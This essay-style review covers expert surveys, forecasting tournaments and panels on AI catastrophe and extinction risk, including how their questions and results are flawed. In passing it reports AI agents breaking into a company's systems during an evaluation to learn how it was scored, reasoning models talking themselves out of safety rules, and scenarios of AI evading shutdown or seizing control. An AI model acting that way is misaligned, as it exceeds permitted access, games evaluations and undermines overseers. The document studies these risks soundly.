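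Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors, and some company researchers admitted that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for companies. If so, the divide would exist even if working at a company changed nobody's mind. The four researchers who had left leading companies could help to separate these explanations, since they had seen the work from inside and their pay no longer depended on it. Their views on the path were mixed, which fits the idea that incentives or selection matter. But four people are too few to settle the question, and they may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues.

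Field and colleagues recruited several of the academics through papers those academics had written on self-improving AI or related topics, so their caution is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity. The academics attributed their caution to their field's history of broken promises.

### What became of the 2022 objections

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Conitzer says that academics' caution about speculation has weakened. Conitzer remembers three main groups at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California: people from technology companies, academics, and futurists. The academics disliked speculation because earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. A stranger at Conitzer's table opened the conversation by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen, a question Conitzer found absurdly forward.

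In November 2026, Conitzer wrote that people are no longer easy to sort into such groups. Academics remain somewhat more cautious, but AI can already do so much that discussing its dangers takes little speculation. Some researchers now say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet "seem to live their lives as before".

This is one person's impression, which Conitzer formed partly at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where most people opposed letting AI improve itself. But what AI can do has in fact changed, and that change has removed the basis of several objections that Gates heard.

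The objection that current progress doesn't lead towards AGI made some sense in early 2022, but it is very hard to defend now that AI succeeds at mathematical and programming challenges and writes research papers from scratch. Conitzer, who describes these abilities, finds it hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't manage soon. The claim that machines lack creativity is just as hard to defend, since AI now produces new research ideas, including one that Conitzer saw in economic theory. AI also reached this level without a human childhood and before anyone fully understood the brain. Someone could still argue that AI needs a body for physical work such as plumbing, but the extinction narrative depends far more on planning and invention.

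The objection that AGI would need a new paradigm is harder to assess. Only 27% of respondents in Field's survey thought existing methods could produce AGI, which now looks too pessimistic. Today's systems still rely on neural networks, but developers have added a great deal to them since 2022. Whether these additions amount to a new paradigm depends largely on how "paradigm" is defined.

Some interviewees told Gates that nobody could predict how advanced AI would fail until it was closer, or design safeguards without knowing what kind of AGI to expect. Gates had some sympathy for this view if AGI was centuries away. These reasons to wait barely apply now, because researchers can study systems that already do much of what the interviewees thought was distant. Anyone who held this view in 2022 should, by their own reasoning, take the problem more seriously today.

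Gates also conceded in 2022 that instrumental incentives didn't arise in current systems. That is no longer clearly true. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored. Breaking into a computer system to help with an assigned task is an instrumental action, though it isn't the same as resisting shutdown. Conitzer notes that people still disagree about how much to blame the AI in such incidents and how much to blame the humans who instructed it and chose its environment.

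Progress in AI has strengthened one objection to these arguments. Many researchers told Gates that designers wouldn't give an advanced AI a goal as crude as the boat's, which was to score points. Language models do usually understand what people mean, as Turner observed, so the boat is now a poor example of how AI fails. But a system can understand an instruction perfectly and still not follow it. Conitzer mentions that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have recently tended to argue themselves out of following their own safety rules.

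The objections about testing and oversight remain unresolved because they are predictions about how people will manage systems more capable than today's. Conitzer doubts that anyone clearly anticipated several of the safety failures of the past two years, which is a reason to doubt that tests will catch every failure in advance. But people noticed those failures and survived them, so a sceptic can say that trial and error still works. The two sides disagree about whether trial and error will keep working once an AI can hide its failures or prevent people from correcting them.

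Some people said that alignment needn't be perfect, or that misuse was the bigger problem, and greater AI capability is not evidence against either view. Misuse is, if anything, more worrying than it was in 2022, since an AI that can break into computer systems is also useful to criminals.

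## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

A researcher who writes 5% on a survey form faces no penalty for answering carelessly and never has to defend the number to someone who would have written 0.1%. The organisers of forecasting tournaments and standing panels try to fix this by rewarding accuracy, asking for written reasons and letting people with opposing views argue. They sometimes also put the same question to the same people again.

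Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels have produced more careful numbers but not much agreement. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimate. A panel that began in 2025 can track individuals' views over time, but the question it had repeated by July 2026 was about how important AI will be, not whether it will be catastrophic.

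### How to reward a forecast for 2100

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for this subject. Forecasters normally learn from their scores, but nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, and reliable short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. For every question about a date after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Closer predictions earned higher scores, a method the institute calls reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

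Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to listen to each other, but it rewards knowing what others think, whether or not those views are right. People who do well at it also tend to do well at short-range forecasting, but it is unknown whether this holds for forecasts about 2100.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity, about 30 of whom specialized in AI. (Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute and swaps the two group sizes in the text, but the table lists 88 superforecasters on the AI questions alone.) Over four stages, participants refined their own forecasts and reasons in discussion with teams of other forecasters.

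### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes each outcome.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
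| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' 3% is hard to compare with the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey of the same summer, because the survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment. If machines permanently ruled over eight billion living people, that would be neither an extinction nor a catastrophe under the tournament's definitions.

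The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of nearly eight for extinction and less than six for catastrophe. Some of the superforecasters' doubts were specifically about killing everyone. Their teams argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places. Most of the objections Gates heard from researchers were instead about whether AI would misbehave dangerously at all. The superforecasters' arguments are good reasons to think extinction less likely than catastrophe, but they don't rule out disempowerment, because an AI could take control without killing everyone.

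Other participants replied that an AI could attack in many ways, such as by engineering diseases or disrupting supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Some thought it could destroy humanity without meaning to, by using up resources that people need or by cooling the planet to suit itself.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%.

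The superforecasters still gave lower odds of extinction than the AI experts when both groups were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, so their lower estimates may not be due only to expecting AGI to arrive late or never. The institute asked this after the tournament, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, while the same people's earlier median for extinction by AI was 0.225%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

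Hadshar reads this as a more than fourfold rise for the superforecasters, but the follow-up question was about "human extinction" and didn't specify AI as the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1% in the tournament, so the change in wording could explain some or all of the apparent rise. The two groups' estimates still differed sixfold when both assumed that AGI would arrive, so they disagreed about its effects as well as its timing.

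### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. They find this puzzling if people carefully update their beliefs on evidence, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, which is easier when nobody will ever prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

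That pattern could reflect wishful or fearful thinking, or a belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable. Someone with that belief would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

The discussions may also have been too thin to persuade anyone. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers encouraged people to spread their attention widely. One superforecaster later said that discussion became much less useful after a couple of weeks, and that many colleagues dismissed recent AI progress as more hype without looking closely. Other participants complained of low effort and illogical answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050.

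Of the experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median may reflect that movement's worries about AI as much as the views of AI specialists. Everyone also received background material listing seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. Reading these may have kept the AI experts' estimates near 5%, though the superforecasters read them too and gave much lower estimates.

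Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, were less worried than the rest of their own group. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave extinction by 2100 a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. But the top fifth was only five people, too few to be a reason to trust the lower numbers. The superforecasters' high scores are also less impressive because they did better than the experts overall only by predicting one another, and they belong to a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

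### The first questions to come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

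The superforecasters and experts tied on the 38 short-range questions, so their accuracy gives no simple reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the experts' 3%. Even a clear win would have been weak evidence about 2100, because the questions covered climate, disease and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and the people most worried about AI had made typical short-range forecasts.

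The shared mistake about AI is more informative. Some superforecasters had argued that AI was unlikely to become powerful enough to threaten anyone within the period, and that argument is weaker if progress is faster than they assumed. Faster progress would not affect the separate argument that killing everyone is hard.

### Looking for the question that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, more time and a single subject. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried participants were specialists whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the median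 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

Both groups estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. In such a collapse, the world's population would stay below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

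The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to the five-point drop. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain why the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's case well.

The main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. For each candidate question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would believe after a "yes" and after a "no". The institute used these estimates to calculate how much closer the two sides could expect their views to be once the answer was known.

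A made-up example shows why the result is usually small. Suppose a worried person at 25% thinks there is a 60% chance that AI passes some test by 2030, and would move to 29% if it does and 19% if it doesn't. A sceptic at 1% thinks there is only a 20% chance, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. If AI passes, the gap grows from 24 points to 26. If it fails, the gap shrinks to 18.5. Someone who splits the difference and gives AI a 40% chance of passing would expect a gap of:

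0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 18.5 = 21.5 points

So even an informative test closes only about a tenth of the gap on average. If both people had given a pass the same probability, the expected gap would not have shrunk, because each person's possible moves up and down would have cancelled out. A crux can bring two sides together only to the extent that they expect different things before 2030.

The best real crux was whether the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, would find before 2030 that AI systems can act autonomously, including by evading shutdown outside a controlled setting. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Most of the disagreement was about questions that no event before 2030 would settle, such as how often AI systems will develop goals that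 lead to human extinction and how well society will respond.

Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This is reasonable if a respected colleague's change of mind would signal new evidence, but it also means that opinion within each group could stay the same for a long time while everyone waits for others to change first.

The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps.

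The sceptics and the worried group differed by a factor of more than 150 on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI this century. Their estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a huge fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median for such an outcome was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Asking only about the years to 2100 makes the sceptics look far more relaxed than they are. Several of them considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that sceptics, too, would treat a 1% risk as high.

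### A standing panel

The tournament and the collaboration ended after a few months. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel meant to run for three years, with a new set of questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the panel's purpose as mapping the full range of expert and public beliefs about AI and the reasons for them.

The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Not every member answers each survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, summarises answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

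This group is much broader than the tournament's 30 or so AI experts, and its experts' professions made little difference to their answers. In the first three waves, the institute compared every pair of professions on each question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Field and colleagues did find a clear divide between academics and company researchers, but they interviewed 25 people in depth about one disputed idea.

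Many of the panel's questions depend on whether AI progress by the end of 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself.

The slow scenario has AI rarely solving hard problems, and that part already seems out of date. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, more than four years before the scenario's end date. A year earlier, the panellists' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would at least substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem such as this one by 2040. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to master the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but QbitAI reported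 in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) that an OpenAI model had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The slow scenario also includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, though, so a panellist could still think it the best overall match for 2030.

### Votes reported as probabilities

In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed that the experts had been asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

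As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out, the answers to these two questions can differ a great deal. Take a panellist who thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of her colleagues to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote is:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

A reader of the original report would have thought that a panellist who answered 30% gave the rapid scenario a 30% chance. But another panellist might give the same answer because he expects 30% of his colleagues to exaggerate progress, even though he is sure it will be moderate.

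Probably few people did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted answering as if it asked for a plain probability. If most panellists made the same mistake, the original report may have described their beliefs fairly accurately by accident. Nobody can tell whether they did, so titotal thinks the result will always need a caveat.

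The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the votes, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, its research director, also objected that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and that this error had no large effect on them. titotal accepted both points and suggested asking for the plain probability of the scenario as well as a forecast of the vote.

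The institute was right to want a question it could score, but the one it chose has a serious drawback. It doesn't give the panel's probabilities for how fast AI will progress, which are among the things readers most want to know from such a panel. The correction also limits how the panel's later forecasts of catastrophe can be used, because each assumes a particular scenario. Combining them into a single overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, which vote shares don't provide.

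Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a similar problem. It says under one heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. The question was whether more than half of the panel would *agree* by 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. The 2050 date came from a follow-up question that told people to assume this would happen. Someone who gives an 80% chance of agreement by 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes by 2100, gives a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. That person would reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

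### The same people nine months later

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel repeated a question about AI's importance from its first wave, in summer 2025. Panellists divided 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"), and the rise of humans is at level 10.

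The table shows the average expected level for AI in 2040, counting only people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This change can't be due to new recruits, as changes in the AI Impacts series might be. But it is small, and individual forecasts moved in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest moved by one level or less. People who remain on a panel for nine months may also differ from those who drop out.

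The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. In the tournament, months of discussion with experts had barely changed the superforecasters' forecasts. Nine months of AI progress seem to have changed their minds more than the arguments did, although the two exercises covered different things.

The experts have moved only slightly towards expecting AI to be as important as the extinction and utopia narratives both require. Across all respondents in each wave, the chance experts gave of AI reaching at least level 8 (as important as electricity) rose from 63% in 2025 to about 70% in 2026. The chance they gave of it reaching at least level 9 (as important as farming) rose only from 32% to 35%.

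The scale doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Level 10 could describe AI that ended poverty or AI that ended humanity, so the repeated question doesn't show whether the same people became more hopeful or more afraid. The spring wave did include a question about whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect. More than two thirds of the experts also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

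The panel has kept underestimating AI, as the tournament's forecasters did. In the spring wave, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

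The wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026 was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| By | If AI progress is slow to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

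The tournament used almost the same definition of catastrophe, and its AI experts gave a median of 12% by 2100. The panel's figure is lower even in the rapid scenario, but this may reflect who was asked rather than a change in experts' views since 2022. The panel includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's experts worked on threats to humanity and often had links to effective altruism. Measuring a change would require asking the panel the same question again.

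The figures are relevant to why AI Impacts respondents moved their dates earlier without raising their median estimate for catastrophe. The panel's experts think the speed of progress matters a great deal. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a tenth of humanity died.

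The panellists' conditional answers imply that those who come to expect progress closer to rapid than slow should raise their estimates of the risk this century, to as much as five times their current level. AI has repeatedly beaten their forecasts, so some of them should probably be raising their estimates already. If, in a later wave, they expect faster progress but give the same overall risk, either they have become more confident about safety or their conditional answers did not express firm beliefs.

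Both groups thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The public, though generally less optimistic about AI, gave only 35%. Experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, which would be a loss of control to other people rather than to machines.

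These studies define "catastrophic" very differently. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the 2025 Delphi study, reports that experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The Delphi study counted anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion. The panel's much lower estimate, 1% by 2030, is for an event that kills more than 800 million people. The panel would class a $100 billion loss with no deaths as a "major harm event" rather than a catastrophe.

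### What experts expect if things go well

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the panel's wave of 16 June to 7 July 2026 also included direct questions about benefits. The medians in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Experts' forecast | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
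| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts also expected that, if AI progressed rapidly, rich economies would be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in 14 years at 5%. These gains would be among the greatest improvements in human history, but they fall well short of the utopian narrative, in which scarcity ends and people may stop ageing. Experts gave only a one-in-ten chance that rich economies would be growing by 10% or more.

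They also did not expect everyone to share the gains. Their median forecast for growth in developing countries was close to 6% even with rapid progress, about what those countries achieved in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, leaving poor countries without their usual way to grow. Many doubted that new treatments would do much about malaria or tuberculosis in the near term, because the obstacles are poverty and weak health systems.

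The experts' medians allow a very rough comparison of harms and benefits. Moving from slow to rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the median chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people, which is equivalent to 64 million expected deaths. It also prevents 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases, so it would take more than 50 years to save as many lives. This comparison leaves out the extra decade of life expectancy, which would benefit far more people, and the possibility that a catastrophe would kill many more than 800 million. The stakes are large on both sides, and someone could accept all the medians and still not know whether to hope for rapid progress.

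Panellists were least utopian about happiness. When people around the world rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44, and it has barely changed in more than a decade. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. Some panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had shifted the average much. Others thought that the wealth created by AI would go to a few people, or that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose", which the practitioners in Finland and Singapore had also feared when they imagined life without work.

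## Surveys of AI safety specialists and statements by laboratory staff

AI safety specialists give the highest estimates of catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related work gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median among published AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. In September 2026, several Anthropic researchers said publicly that AI could kill everyone.

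This may not mean that experts have become far more alarmed. Most AI safety specialists chose the work because they were already worried, and surveys of such people in 2020 and 2021 had found medians of 10% and 30%. The public statements show that some people at the top of the leading companies fear losing control of AI, but not how many employees share that fear or how likely those employees think a catastrophe is.

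### Two surveys of risk researchers

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) answered. They released the results in 2021. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) answered. Both surveys went to people at Bensinger's institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy. The table also includes the 2026 survey of safety leaders.

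| Fieldwork | Answers | What people estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | 75 | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | 44 | A drastically less valuable future, because people did too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| May 2021 | 44 | A drastically less valuable future, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
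| February 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Specialists are unlikely to have tripled their estimates in the nine months between the first two surveys. Part of the difference comes from who replied. Five of Bensinger's respondents said they worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their mean answer to the question about AI systems' behaviour was 80%. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked there. Without the five institute staff, Bensinger's mean falls from 40% to about 35%. Among the 22 respondents who named a different employer, the mean was 28%, not far above the 23% that Carlier and colleagues found.

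The answer formats may also have affected the results. Bensinger asked for a number, while Carlier and colleagues offered a list with fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. One person who answered 65% in the 2020 survey later said they had worried about making the whole community look weird.

Bensinger also asked respondents to compare the future with how good it could have been, which is an unusual standard. One respondent noted that a future "far better than the present" might still count as drastically worse than the best one available. Someone who believes a strong version of the utopian narrative could therefore give a high probability of failure while expecting a world most people would be delighted to live in.

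The 2020 survey asked about more than extinction from unaligned AI. Its question also covered wars and deliberate misuse, and it counted futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an essay about the survey, reports that individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%, and that the median would have been about 25% if nobody made a dedicated effort to prevent a catastrophe. The essay's conclusion, that people in the field mostly put the chance of extinction from unaligned AI at around 10%, is narrower than the survey question.

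### Several kinds of catastrophe

Carlier and colleagues mainly wanted to know which catastrophes specialists had in mind. They told respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then asked how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that happened:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose control once the systems are capable enough.
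- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence over the future. A police AI told to reduce the crime rate, for example, might make crimes harder to report.
- AI makes a war between humans more likely or more destructive.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had a higher median, 20%, though few people had described any such scenario in public. Respondents disagreed sharply, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. They also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

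The first three scenarios, in which AI systems themselves take or erode human control, had a median combined probability of 50%. Half of the overall 10% is 5%, which is a rough guide to the probability that the typical specialist gave that kind of catastrophe in 2020.

The survey also suggests that the most famous extinction scenario, the single hostile system, had lost support among specialists. Of the respondents, 69% said they considered it less likely than they had in their first year in the field. However, they were relying on memory, and some may have lowered their estimate only because they had come to expect another disaster first.

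### Safety leaders in February 2026

The 59 leaders in the 2026 survey were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. They were the respondents who agreed to let the organisers share their answers. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. (A language model wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers say they checked its claims by hand.)

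The 25% and the AI Impacts survey's 5% came from different kinds of respondents, so the difference does not show that estimates rose. The nine imaginary researchers described earlier gave estimates of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 40 and 80%, with a median of 5%. If only those who gave at least 10% went to work in AI safety, the median among specialists would be 40%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

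The summit question was about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and it also didn't mention AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but their answers can't be separated by cause.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future after today's kind of humans had gone. Respondents who expected the same future could therefore give very different probabilities.

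The earlier specialist surveys make a better baseline, and the 2026 figure of 25% falls between their medians. Specialists have become more worried if the 2020 survey is the right comparison, but not if Bensinger's is. The 2020 survey's 50-year median was only 5%, which would make the increase larger. The very worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration also began at 25%, so the 2026 figure is not new for this kind of group.

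Forty-three of the 59 leaders wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they wanted slightly fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. They also wanted more work on "better futures", meaning improving the long-term future beyond mere survival.

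One attendee objected that the organisers had partly chosen people who already shared a set of ideas, recommended essays promoting some of those ideas, and then polled the attendees. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Even if so, that doesn't address the objection to how attendees were chosen. Other critics named groups they thought the survey under-represented, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause.

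### How far self-selection can raise an average

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who answered a survey both before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised both figures.

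A second question allows a cleaner comparison because other surveys had used identical wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some of the gap may be due to the two years between the surveys or to the difference in respondents, since only four of the 89 audience members were undergraduates. But much of it is surely because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

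The ten self-described experts in the audience were the least likely to change their answers. Eight gave the same answer afterwards and two gave a lower one, while 60% of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates.

### The statements of 2023 and 2026

The priority question came from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So did people from outside the field, such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

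A signer didn't need to think extinction was likely. Even a 0.1% chance means an expected eight million deaths, which many people would consider enough to make the risk a global priority. For example, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI the largest share of extra money despite putting the risk below 1%.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from employees of leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July. The website soon listed 1,171 signers, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The statement opens, "AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed." It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and warns that progress could speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems.

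The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement does not mention extinction. It combines a mild version of the utopian narrative with a fear of losing control.

### What a signature shows

The statement doesn't include the number of employees who had a chance to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers by each company's staff count on LinkedIn.

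| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
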